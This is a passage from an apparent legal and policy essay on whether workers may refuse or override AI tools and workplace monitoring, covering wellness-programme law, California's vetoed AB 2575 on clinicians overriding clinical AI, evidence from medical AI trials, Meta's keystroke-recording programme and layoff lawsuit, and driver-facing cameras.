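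Earlier studies probably erred by comparing people who joined with people who did not. In Illinois, about 56% of the invited employees completed the first stage of the programme. In the year before it began, these employees already had lower medical bills and healthier habits than those who stayed out. Comparing the two groups would have made the programme look effective, but the invited employees as a whole did no better than the control group.

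This selection makes fees for declining harder to defend. If people who decline tend to have higher medical bills, a fee mostly makes insurance more expensive for less healthy employees, many of whom the Commission is supposed to protect from discrimination. The Illinois team also varied the rewards at random. Raising the payment for the screening and questionnaire from nothing to $100 increased completion by about 12 percentage points, but another $100 added only about four, and more than a third still declined. Many of them presumably had reasons that a modest payment could not overcome, so to persuade them an employer would need a reward or fee large enough to raise doubts about whether joining was voluntary.

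Employers could easily make the same mistake with AI. Suppose a consulting firm finds that consultants who use its AI assistant every day bill 15% more than those who avoid it, and it cuts the avoiders' bonuses. If the daily users already billed 15% more in the year before the assistant arrived, the comparison doesn't show that the assistant raised their billing. The firm could test this by randomising access, as the Illinois researchers did, and giving the assistant to half its consultants first. An employer that argues in court that exempting a worker from AI would cause undue hardship should expect the worker's lawyer to ask for evidence.

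The null result for wellness programmes is weak evidence about AI, because those programmes are supposed to save money slowly by changing habits outside work, whereas a coding assistant is used in the work itself and could change an engineer's output within a day.

### What it costs to decline

The financial penalties for refusal in the wellness cases are easy to compare with the penalties for not using AI. An analyst who earns $90,000 might have a target bonus of 10%, or $9,000. If AI use counts for a fifth of her performance review and she scores nothing on it, she loses $1,800. If her firm pays no bonus to anyone who fails that part of the review, she loses the full $9,000.

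| What the worker declines | Cost per year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago's wellness programme | $600 per person | The court did not decide whether it was voluntary |
| Yale's wellness programme | $1,300 | Yale settled and suspended the fee |
| A programme at the 2016 limit | About $1,800 | The court found the limit unjustified |
| Orion's health assessment | About $4,960 | The court found it voluntary |
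| AI use, worth a fifth of the analyst's bonus | $1,800 | No legal limit |
| AI use, as a condition of the analyst's whole bonus | $9,000 | No legal limit |

The smaller AI penalty equals the sum that troubled Bates, and the larger one is nearly twice what Schobert paid. The pressure a sum creates depends on income, which is why Bates faulted the Commission for ignoring it. A loss of $1,800 is 2% of the analyst's salary but almost 8% of the pay of someone on $23,000. A missed promotion would cost more than either bonus. If the promotion came with a 10% rise, the analyst would lose another $9,000 every year until she was promoted.

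The law treats these costs differently because wellness programmes are an exception to a general ban on employers demanding medical information. Employers can collect it through these programmes only if workers give it voluntarily, and the size of the penalty for refusing is evidence of whether they did. No law bars employers from requiring AI use. The analyst's firm could make it compulsory, so whether she chose freely has no legal significance. The payments also differ in purpose. Schobert's premium was unrelated to her job performance, while the analyst's firm can say it is paying for a way of working it believes is better.

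The wellness rules apply when an AI product collects health data. If an employer offers cheaper insurance to drivers who wear an EEG headband that detects fatigue, participation probably has to be voluntary. If an employer gives staff a health-coaching chatbot that asks whether heart disease runs in the family, the employer has probably requested genetic information. Employees must be able to skip the question without losing any reward.

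### Genes and tools

Supporters of a law to protect workers who refuse AI tools could present the genetic statute as a model, because Congress passed it before many employers had discriminated on genetic grounds. But workers choose to refuse AI tools, whereas they do not choose their genes. The EEOC's *What You Should Know* also explains the ban on using genetic information by saying that it is "not relevant to an individual's current ability to work". A raised risk of colon cancer does not affect how well someone processes invoices today, but a worker who refuses an AI tool may process fewer of them.

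American law often protects choices, so the fact that a worker chose to refuse AI does not count much against her. Avary did not choose his genes, but he did choose to refuse the blood test, and that refusal is the better parallel for refusing AI. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act now protects people who make the same choice, and it also covers the decision to see a genetic counsellor. Title VII protects religion, which people can change.

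The effect on output matters more. Employers lose almost nothing when they cannot test their staff's DNA, because the results would not have shown who was good at the job. But if they cannot require AI, they may lose a tenth of an engineer's time, as in the earlier example of a coding assistant that saves four hours a week. The genetic statute could work without an undue-hardship exception because employers lost so little by complying. A law protecting people who refuse AI would need such an exception, or would have to let employers judge refusers on the work they produce.

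The analogy with genetic discrimination works best for a worker whose refusal does not affect her output. Suppose two translators deliver equally good work at the same speed, and their agency cuts the pay of the one who never opens its AI tool. The agency can infer as little about her ability from her refusal as from her genes. She would have a good moral claim to equal pay, but none under current law. If she delivered half as many pages as her colleague, the agency could pay her less for a reason unrelated to prejudice.

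Congress acted early on genetic discrimination because states had sterilised people and screened them by race, and because public fear of discrimination threatened to keep patients away from useful tests. Employers have dismissed some people for not signing up to AI tools, but there is no comparable record of abuse, and a law protecting refusal would not obviously encourage anyone to use AI. Legislating early could still be worthwhile if it would be harder later, for instance because employers had by then reorganised most jobs around the tools.

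Genetic law is a closer precedent for cognitive augmentation, where the employer wants to change the worker's body. Several states have also banned compulsory microchip implants. Genetic law may even apply to augmentation directly. The Commission's regulations, which Totenberg quoted in *Lowe*, define genetic tests to include those that predict how a person will react to a drug or a particular dose. An airline that offered its pilots a stimulant could not ask them to take such a test to find out who would benefit most, and could not ground a pilot because of the result.

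## Clinicians who override AI

When a clinician refuses AI, the consequences may affect a patient. A nurse may delay lifesaving antibiotics by dismissing a correct sepsis alarm, or have a patient treated for an infection he does not have by following a false one. In both cases the nurse has used the tool, so the legal question is whether the employer may punish the nurse for how they responded to its output.

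In 2023, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and most of those hospitals got them from their electronic health records vendor, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026). In 2026 the California legislature passed AB 2575, a bill to protect clinicians who override these systems, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

### What AB 2575 would have protected

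The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), applied to clinical decision support systems, which it defined as AI systems whose predictions or recommendations help clinicians decide on diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. It excluded software for routine tasks such as booking appointments. An employer could not retaliate or discriminate against a worker "based solely on" her override of the output. This protection applied only if she was providing direct patient care and using professional judgment within her scope of practice (the tasks her licence allows).

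The same ban covered workers who relied on the output. Liz Ortega, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, told Capitol Weekly in the article *AB 2575* that health workers were in a "double bind" because their bosses expected them to follow the software and blamed them when it was wrong.

Under the bill, clinicians still had to meet the standard of care (the skill and attention expected of a competent colleague), exercise independent judgment, and follow state nursing rules and their employer's written policies. For example, a sepsis alarm might go off for a man who has just walked back from physiotherapy with a fast pulse. If his nurse took his temperature and blood pressure, found nothing wrong, recorded the results and dismissed the alarm, the hospital could not have punished her solely for the override, even if he turned out to have sepsis. If she had dismissed the alarm without looking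 at him, the hospital could have disciplined her for failing to assess a patient.

The duty to follow written policies could have defeated the whole protection, because a hospital could order its nurses to obey every alarm and punish them for disobeying. The drafters saw this, and under the final text a worker could be protected without following a policy that required her to accept the software's output, defer to it or refrain from overriding it. She would probably still have had to follow a rule that she record her reasons and call a doctor within 15 minutes, since it would not have stopped her from overriding the software. A hospital could also have copied the software's thresholds into a protocol that never mentioned the software. The bill would not have protected a nurse who departed from that protocol, because she would have broken an ordinary policy.

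The word "solely" weakened the protection further, because a hospital that punished a nurse for an override and for two late arrivals could have argued that the override was not the only reason. California's general whistleblower law is much more favourable to workers. An employee has to show only that her report was a contributing factor in the punishment, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

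Under the bill, a worker could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces wage and retaliation laws. The Commissioner would have had to investigate, and could have ordered temporary relief in the meantime, issued citations or sued. The hospital could have offered evidence of another reason for its action, such as poor care. But the bill did not require the Commissioner to decide whether the care had been poor, and the Commissioner's findings would not have settled a malpractice suit or a licensing case.

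A separate section of the bill concerned lawsuits by patients. If sepsis software gave a dying patient a low score and his nurse did nothing, the section would have stopped the software's developer and the hospital from arguing that her failure to override the score was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that ends an earlier wrongdoer's responsibility for the harm. They could still have argued that she shared the fault, and a jury could have assigned her, say, 30% of it. Hospitals are liable for their employees' negligence anyway, so the section would have mattered most in suits against developers.

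### From April to September

The bill that reached Newsom was much narrower than the one lawmakers debated in the spring. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) describes the largest cuts, which Ortega accepted in April after hospitals, doctors and technology companies objected.

| | 9 April | 23 April | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Any hardware or software with a medical or nursing purpose | Systems that inform clinical decisions | AI systems that aid diagnosis, treatment or timing |
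| Punishment banned | For overriding it, or for complying if the employer had approved it | Solely for overriding or relying on the output | Solely for overriding or relying on the output |
| Replacing workers' judgment with technology | Banned | No rule | No rule |
| Information about the software | Notice to staff and patients | Notice to staff | None |
| Employer's written policies | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Binding, unless they require deference |

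Dropping the duty to inform staff saved the most money. The University of California had estimated that the April version would cost it about $30 million a year, mainly to collect data from vendors about every system. By the summer, a much weaker duty remained, which let staff ask for an inventory of the systems and a summary of how each one worked, according to CalMatters bill summaries (2026). Senators removed that too in August. The removal matters to clinicians because a nurse deciding whether to trust a score needs to know which patients the software tends to get wrong.

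Even the reduced bill nearly failed. On 28 August the Senate voted 18 to 10 for it, with 12 senators not voting (LegiScan, *CA AB2575*, 2026), but a bill needs 21 votes to pass. The senators agreed to vote again, and the bill passed both houses three days later.

### Nurses, hospitals and doctors

The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill with the state's labour federation. The association's president, Sandy Reding, argued in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that nurses catch errors every day before they reach the patient, and that hospitals wanted machines to overrule nurses. The union also pointed to nurses' existing duty to advocate for their patients, which includes telling doctors when a treatment seems wrong.

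In March a coalition led by the California Hospital Association (2026) argued that the software saves lives, citing tools that detect sepsis early, find blocked arteries in the scans of stroke patients and check prescriptions for dangerous interactions. It also praised "hard-stop" alerts, which prevent a clinician from placing an order. The evidence on these alerts is more mixed than the letter suggests. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a nearly hard stop against prescribing a certain antibiotic with the blood thinner warfarin. Clinicians who received the alert dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the control group, but the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. AB 2575 would not have banned hard stops, because it forbade punishing clinicians for an override but did not require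 software to allow one.

The coalition also claimed that no AI tool goes into use without a thorough assessment. That is doubtful, at least nationally. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 survey in *Health Affairs* and found that only 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients.

The hospitals' best argument concerned mistakes by staff. By 18 August the California Hospital Association was warning senators, in *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), that a hospital could face liability for using peer review or discipline to correct a clinician who had wrongly overridden an alert. In April, a committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, had raised a similar concern in its *Bill Analysis* (2026), that the ban on retaliation might shield employees from professional accountability. Ortega and the Senate answered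 much of this by listing the duties that the bill did not affect. The hospital association still says, in *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, that the bill would have prohibited action against a worker even when a patient was harmed. This is an overstatement, because a hospital could have disciplined a nurse for careless treatment whether or not software was involved. But the worry has some merit. When the override was itself the careless act, a hospital would have had to prove that it was punishing the carelessness, and some managers might have avoided the risk by doing nothing.

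Doctors were divided, and their main association, the California Medical Association, opposed the bill. One reason may be that California forbids most hospitals to employ doctors directly, so a ban on retaliation by employers would have mattered more to nurses. Sarah Rahman, a physician who oversees medical software at Highland Hospital in Oakland, told Capitol Weekly that she agreed with the bill's intent but thought it treated low-risk and high-risk tools alike. An emergency doctor at Kaiser Permanente, speaking anonymously, found AI notes useful but often wanted to delete much of what the software suggested about diagnosis and treatment, and appears not to have been punished for doing so.

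The bill's supporters described pressure to follow the software, but the legislative record does not identify a clinician who lost a job for overriding it, which points to a gap in their case.

### The veto and the law that Newsom signed

Newsom's one stated reason for the veto was that the bill would make the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond that office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). He did not mention the section on patients' lawsuits. Johnson reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026) that he signed seven of the nine AI bills the unions had backed, including limits on using AI to fire people. The veto was therefore not a general rejection of the unions.

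Newsom's objection is only partly persuasive. The Commissioner already judges whether employers' stated reasons for punishing workers are genuine, and often that takes no medical knowledge. If a hospital suspends a nurse for a slow response after an override, but has never suspended anyone else for the same delay, an investigator can infer that the override was the real reason. The drafters had also made sure the Commissioner would not have to make a final decision on the quality of care. The objection is stronger where the override is the only evidence of poor care, because an investigator then needs some view of what a competent nurse would have done to tell a pretext from a real reason. Lawmakers could address this by letting the Commissioner ask the state's nursing or medical board for an opinion.

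Newsom signed Assembly member Mia Bonta's AB 1979 on the same day. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed clinicians can still exercise independent judgment when a decision support system informs care. It also bars them from letting AI independently perform tasks that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or direct unlicensed staff in performing them.

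The stricter spring version would have required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output. Farouk (2026) objected in *Vote NO on AB 1979*, on behalf of the hospital association, that a hospital cannot ensure something that only the individual clinician can do. The phrase "reasonable steps" mostly answers this objection.

AB 1979 gives clinicians the ability to disagree with the software but does not ban retaliation against those who do, and it gives workers no way to complain to the Labor Commissioner. Instead, the medical boards can act against physicians who violate it, and licensing boards can seek an injunction if AI is in effect practising without a licence. If a hospital disciplines a nurse for dismissing an alarm, she could argue that by punishing an override it has failed to take reasonable steps to preserve her judgment. If it fired her,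 she could also sue for wrongful dismissal, because California courts allow such claims when a dismissal violates a public policy found in a statute. AB 2575 would have made that claim easier by declaring clinicians' freedom to use their judgment to be the state's public policy.

### Other laws and bills

An earlier California bill, AB 858, was introduced in 2021 but did not become law. It would have let health workers override both health information technology and clinical practice guidelines when they judged it best for the patient, and would have banned retaliation against them. Covering guidelines gave it an advantage over AB 2575, because a hospital could not have avoided it by moving the software's thresholds into a written protocol. But it also gave hospitals more to fear, because a nurse could have departed from any guideline, including those backed by strong evidence.

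The Right to Override Act (S. 2997), introduced in the Senate in 2025, would protect clinicians nationwide who override AI. It has not passed, and its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027, because unfinished bills lapse.

No state appears to have banned retaliation specifically for overriding AI, but some older laws would protect clinicians in some cases. Texas forbids employers to punish a nurse who refuses to do something that would violate the state's nursing rules, provided she gives that reason at the time. This would help a nurse who refused a hospital's order to give a drug she knew was dangerous for the patient. It would rarely help when following the software and overriding it were both defensible choices.

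California protects health workers who complain about the quality of care, and it presumes retaliation if a hospital punishes them within 120 days of the complaint. A nurse who thinks a sepsis alarm is unreliable would therefore be better protected if she filed a written complaint than if she only kept dismissing the alarm.

### Trials in which AI helped

The best evidence in favour of clinical AI comes from breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, which is the European standard. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

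In results published in 2025, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Radiologists in the AI group had 44% fewer readings to do. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The follow-up, published in January 2026, therefore counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings and are often dangerous ones that radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the AI group fared much worse.

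The trial supports using the software, but it doesn't support denying radiologists a right to override it, because they always decided whether to call a woman back. A German study published in January 2025 shows how much radiologists can disagree with the software. Nora Eisemann and colleagues followed about 463,000 women at 12 screening sites, where radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use AI. Radiologists detected 6.7 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 without it. Some of that gap could come from their choices about when to use AI, although the researchers adjusted for several differences between the groups.

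German radiologists received an alert to look again when they had called a scan normal but software rated it highly suspicious. Of the 3,959 times this happened, they kept their original reading in nearly three-quarters and changed it in 1,077, which led to the discovery of 204 cancers. Requiring radiologists to accept every alert would have brought thousands more women back for tests, most of whom did not have cancer, but most of the 204 cancers would have been missed if radiologists had been allowed to ignore the alerts entirely.

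### When the software is wrong

The mammography software was good. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested both good and biased models in a 2023 experiment, in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with breathing trouble from written cases and chest X-rays. According to the California Assembly, the clinicians were right 73% of the time without help and 76% to 78% with a good model. Their accuracy fell to 62% with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to see pneumonia in patients over 80. Showing the clinicians which part of the X-ray the model had relied on did not solve the problem.

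Training may not solve it either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues had 44 doctors diagnose written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its output. The researchers planted errors in one group's advice for half of the cases. That group scored 73%, against 85% for the doctors who got sound advice. The trial was small and used GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. Better models make fewer mistakes, but clinicians may check a system less after seeing it be right for months.

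All of these clinicians were free to reject the advice, but many did not notice that they should, and a legal right to override helps only those who notice. Some errors are easier to notice than others. When researchers trained models on the records of 15,000 pneumonia patients, one of the most accurate recommended sending people with asthma home. Asthmatics in the records seldom died, because hospitals had given them extra care. An experienced doctor would catch that error, but others are hard to see from a single case. She would be less likely to notice that a tool from 2007 underestimated Black and Latino women's chances of a safe vaginal birth after a caesarean. The tool led doctors to perform more caesareans on those women before a study revealed its bias ten years later. California lawmakers deleted from AB 2575 a required notice that would have listed known biases and limits. That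 notice might do more for safety here than a ban on retaliation.

Clinicians also make mistakes when they override. Karen Nanji and colleagues reported in 2014 that doctors at outpatient clinics overrode about half of their prescription alerts, and that reviewers judged only about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate. That result supports the hospitals' wish to review overrides, but not punishing doctors for them, because a doctor who expects punishment will accept bad alerts along with good ones. Reviewing a sample, as Nanji did, would show a hospital which alerts to fix and which doctors need advice.

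### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Clinicians who always work with AI may get worse at working without it, and would then be less able to tell when to override it. The main evidence comes from four centres in Poland that introduced AI to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies done there without AI, comparing those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after, when the centres were using AI in some colonoscopies but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those they examined without it afterwards.

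A drop of six percentage points in a few months is large, and something other than AI may explain it. The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. The centres also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Their detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, lower than their earlier rate without it, which fits a general explanation such as workload at least as well as a loss of skill.

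Across 21 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in about 44% of colonoscopy patients when they used AI and 36% when they did not. A patient today is therefore probably better off with a doctor who uses the tool, even if the doctor's unaided skill is slowly declining. Hospitals still have a reason to preserve that skill, because software and networks fail. They could schedule regular sessions without AI for all doctors, which would protect the skill better than an individual right to refuse, since that right would preserve it only in the doctors who objected.

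### Refusing the tool altogether

AB 2575 would not have protected a nurse who never opened the sepsis software. She would have had no output to override, and a policy requiring her to look at the score would not have required her to follow it. This limit is sensible when the tool is good, because a nurse who refuses to look at the score ignores some of the evidence, and her patient has no say in that choice. She could still reject the score after considering it with the rest of the evidence.

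The strength of the hospital's case depends on the tool. A screening clinic could use the Swedish figures to justify requiring radiologists to use AI, and could show real hardship if one asked for a religious exemption like Erin Maus's. Without AI, the clinic would need a second radiologist for every scan, which in the Swedish trial meant about 80% more readings, and it would probably find fewer cancers. After *Petersen*, in which a fire department won because nobody answered its medical evidence, a radiologist who wanted to keep an exemption would have to produce her own evidence.

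Hospitals have a weaker case for requiring staff to follow some sepsis software. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported that a widely used model from the records company Epic missed two-thirds of sepsis cases across about 38,000 hospital stays while raising alarms for 18% of all patients. A nurse who stopped paying attention to that model was not being unreasonable. Under at-will employment, her hospital could still order her to respond to every alarm without having to show that the model worked.

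A hospital could also accommodate some doctors who refuse AI with little difficulty. If it already schedules colonoscopies without AI so that its doctors keep their skills, it could assign more of those to a doctor who objects to using AI. It would have to tell the patients, though, and some of them would presumably ask for a doctor who uses it.

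## Refusing to be monitored

Hospital software logs each sepsis alarm a nurse dismisses, so the hospital can count them. Most office software keeps similar logs, and some employers install programs or cameras solely to record staff. In 2026, Meta employees protested against one such program, and 26 Meta workers sued over how they say the company used activity data.

### Meta's keystroke recorder

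In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it was installing software called the Model Capability Initiative on their work computers. The software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took occasional screenshots, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). RTÉ reported that it covered hundreds of websites, including Google, LinkedIn and Slack. Meta wanted examples of how people use computers because its AI models still performed poorly at tasks such as using dropdown menus. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that Meta would use the data only to train models and not to assess performance.

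Meta employees could not opt out of the monitoring software. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), they worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to build systems that could replace them. The fear of being replaced had some basis, since that same week Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote that he wanted AI agents to "primarily do the work" while staff directed and reviewed them.

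*Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the program by early June, when Meta let staff pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Meta did not promise to grant the exemptions, as *'We have heard your concerns'* (Hale, 2026) points out. A pause helps only if workers know that something sensitive is about to appear, but a colleague can send a private message at any time.

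*Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 22 June that Meta had paused the whole program because people across the company could see sensitive data it had collected, including private conversations. An engineer had discovered the problem. The petition had passed 1,800 signatures by then or did so soon after. Meta describes the program as suspended and has indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned. Business Standard reported in September that it was still suspended.

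Meta would have lost very little by exempting objectors. An engineer who refuses to have her keystrokes recorded for training does her job exactly as before, unlike one who refuses a coding assistant, and Meta loses one person's examples out of tens of thousands. This is one of the strongest moral cases for a right to refuse, but the law gave her almost no protection. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that US federal law puts no limit on monitoring workers and that state laws require at most that employers tell staff about it. That is slightly too sweeping. Disability law restricts medical examinations, and a worker with a religious objection could ask for an accommodation, as the West Virginia miner did over the hand scanner, but neither would help someone who objects only because she values her privacy.

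California's constitution protects privacy against private companies as well as the government, but employees have weaker claims if their employer warned them about monitoring. In 2002 a California appeals court held that an insurance executive who had signed his company's monitoring policy could not reasonably expect privacy even on a company computer he kept at home.

### The layoff lawsuit

On 13 July 2026, 26 Meta workers sued over the company's decision to cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce. All had taken or sought protected leave or asked for a disability accommodation. They allege that Meta used AI systems to score and rank staff for the layoffs, drawing on keystrokes, browser history, messages and dashboards showing how many AI tokens each person used (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). They say Meta selected a disproportionate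 number of people on leave because it did not adjust their scores to account for typing less and using fewer tokens.

The workers have not yet proved these allegations. Meta told the Associated Press that such decisions "were and are made by people, not AI" (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*). Linh Doan, a human-resources director at Meta, told the court that managers had used neutral criteria such as job level, tenure, skills and past performance ratings, and that no plaintiff was chosen because of leave or disability.

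Even if Doan's account is correct, the scores could have mattered in one way. The plaintiffs say that Meta's performance reviews depended partly on how much employees had adopted AI, according to Carrier Management (2026). If so, a manager who relied on past ratings could have picked someone whose low AI use had lowered her rating, without any software making the choice. However, the lawsuit does not show that Meta broke Stone's promise. The complaint, as Ortutay and Olson describe it, refers to keystroke and activity data but does not name the Model Capability Initiative as the source.

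On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs temporarily. He found that the workers had raised "serious questions" but had not shown that they were likely to win, and that arbitrators could later compensate them for most of their losses. He was more concerned about four plaintiffs on work visas, who would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. At a hearing on 24 August he said the group was unlikely to get a longer-lasting injunction either (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). The workers wanted an independent audit of the layoffs, and he suggested they ask an arbitrator for it.

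Like most American employees, the workers had signed agreements to settle disputes in private arbitration, so the public may never learn how Meta made its choices. Orrick observed that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened" (quoted in Reuters, *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*, 2026). The lawyer Christine Webber told Reuters that a worker who proved in arbitration that a system discriminated could not share the evidence with colleagues.

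Even if the plaintiffs win, people who refuse AI may gain nothing, because the claims depend on protected leave and disability. Suppose two engineers at Meta both had a token count of zero in March, one because she was on leave after having a baby and the other because he dislikes chatbots. If Meta laid off both because of the count, only she would have a claim under federal family leave law.

### Cameras in delivery vans

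Employers have a better reason to monitor workers whose mistakes can kill people. Mining companies use cameras that watch haul-truck drivers' eyes for signs of sleep, and many trucking companies have installed similar ones. In early 2021 Amazon began putting Netradyne cameras in its delivery vans. Each has four lenses, one facing the driver, and software that checks for events such as phone use, speeding or a missed stop sign.

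The drivers work for small contractors that deliver for Amazon. In March 2021 Motherboard, the technology site of Vice, reported that drivers had to sign a form consenting to the collection of biometric data, including facial information, or lose their jobs. Amazon had about 75,000 such drivers in the United States. One in Denver, who gave only the name Vic, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that he had quit over the cameras because he considered them a violation of his privacy.

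Amazon said that in a pilot over two million miles in 2020, accidents fell by 48% and distracted driving by 45%. Amazon did not publish enough detail to check whether other changes, such as emptier roads during the pandemic, contributed.

The best evidence on crashes is older and concerns simpler devices. Peter Wouters and John Bos (2000) studied 840 vehicles in Belgian and Dutch fleets, 270 of which had recorders that logged how people drove. They compared changes in accident rates after the recorders were installed with changes in similar vehicles without them, and estimated that the recorders reduced accidents by about 20%. Nobody appears to have published a large randomised trial of AI cameras that measured crashes. Crashes are rare, so such a trial would need thousands of vehicles.

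Researchers therefore usually count risky driving instead. Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of Virginia Tech studied two trucking companies that used cameras triggered by events such as hard braking. For four weeks the cameras only recorded. For the next 13 weeks, managers also coached drivers with the footage, and safety-related events per mile fell by 37% at one company and 52% at the other. The study had no control group, so other factors may have caused some of the fall.

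In 2017, Jennifer Bell and colleagues at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health reported a controlled study of 315 vehicles at two companies over about two years. In one period, a light in the cab warned drivers after a harsh manoeuvre. In another, supervisors also reviewed video of drivers' mistakes with them. The odds of risky driving were about 48% lower with the lights and coaching than in the control group, but the lights alone made no significant difference.

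If coaching produces the benefit, an employer has a good reason to want the footage, and a driver who accepts a warning light but will not let her manager watch her is refusing the part that helps. Fatigue may be different, because an alarm can plausibly wake a sleepy driver without anyone else knowing. In another 2017 study, Michael Fitzharris and colleagues tested a camera that detects when a truck driver's eyes close for too long. Compared with silent recording, an alarm in the cab reduced fatigue events by 66%, and alerting the company as well reduced them by 95%. One of the researchers worked for the camera's maker, and fewer fatigue events do not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

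Since July 2024, every new car, van, lorry and bus sold in the EU has needed a system that warns a drowsy driver, and manufacturers must keep the data inside the vehicle and away from third parties. The rules do not stop an employer from adding its own camera. But an alarm that gives a warning without reporting to the employer would be a sensible accommodation for a driver who objects only to surveillance. An employer could still argue that it needs to know who keeps falling asleep, because the alarm does not take a tired driver off the road.

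### False alerts and stress

Amazon drivers told Motherboard later in 2021 that the cameras flagged them for looking at a side mirror or for being too close to a car that had just cut in front of them. The alerts lowered their scores, and some drivers lost bonuses. Even a low error rate can cause many false alerts. If a driver glances at her mirrors 500 times a day and the software mistakes one glance in 500 for distraction, she will get about 20 false alerts in a month of work. A colleague who gets the same number of false alerts, but also picks up his phone five times and is flagged each time, will have 25. If the firm disciplines everyone with more than 15 alerts, it will discipline the careful driver almost entirely for the software's errors.

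A manager who watches the clips can correct this, and coaching requires someone to watch them anyway. It goes uncorrected when a firm acts on the score alone to save the manager's time.

The American Transportation Research Institute, which the trucking industry funds, reported in 2023 that truckers who worked with driver-facing cameras gave them an average approval of about 2.2 out of 10. Monitoring in general seems to raise stress slightly. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers and found a small correlation between electronic monitoring and stress (0.11) and none between monitoring and performance (−0.01). Those results weaken the case for logging an accountant's keystrokes to make him work harder. They are less relevant to cameras in trucks, since an average across all kinds of work can hide an effect on safety.

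### Consent in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 appears to give people a right to refuse biometric collection. A private company may not collect someone's fingerprint, voiceprint, iris scan or scan of hand or face geometry until it has told them in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtained a written release. People can sue without showing harm, for $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally.

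The sums at stake have made employers careful. In 2022 a jury found that the railway BNSF had violated the legal rights of 45,600 truck drivers who had to scan their fingerprints to enter its Illinois yards. The judge awarded $228 million, and BNSF later settled for $75 million. Also in 2022, a federal judge allowed a truck driver to sue the maker of a driver-facing camera over scans of his face.

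But for employment, the Act defines a written release as one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment". An Illinois employer may therefore tell a driver to sign or leave, much as Amazon's contractors did, and the Act does not protect her job if she refuses. Its main benefit to her is that she learns what the camera collects before she decides. The Act also covers only the identifiers it lists, which do not include what people type and click, the data that Meta's software recorded.

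### Emotion recognition

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned employers from using AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not count fatigue as an emotion, and its preamble gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. A German haulier therefore cannot use a camera to detect anger in its drivers, but it can use one to detect drooping eyelids if it complies with privacy law.

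Governor Newsom signed a similar California law, AB 1883, at the end of September 2026, according to Communications Workers of America's *CWA Wins Raft of AI Protections in California*. From January 2027 it will forbid employers to use AI surveillance tools that recognise or predict an employee's emotional state or collect "neural data", meaning measurements of nervous system activity. The penalty is up to $500 per violation, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance*. An earlier version would also have covered tools that recognise people by the way they walk, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

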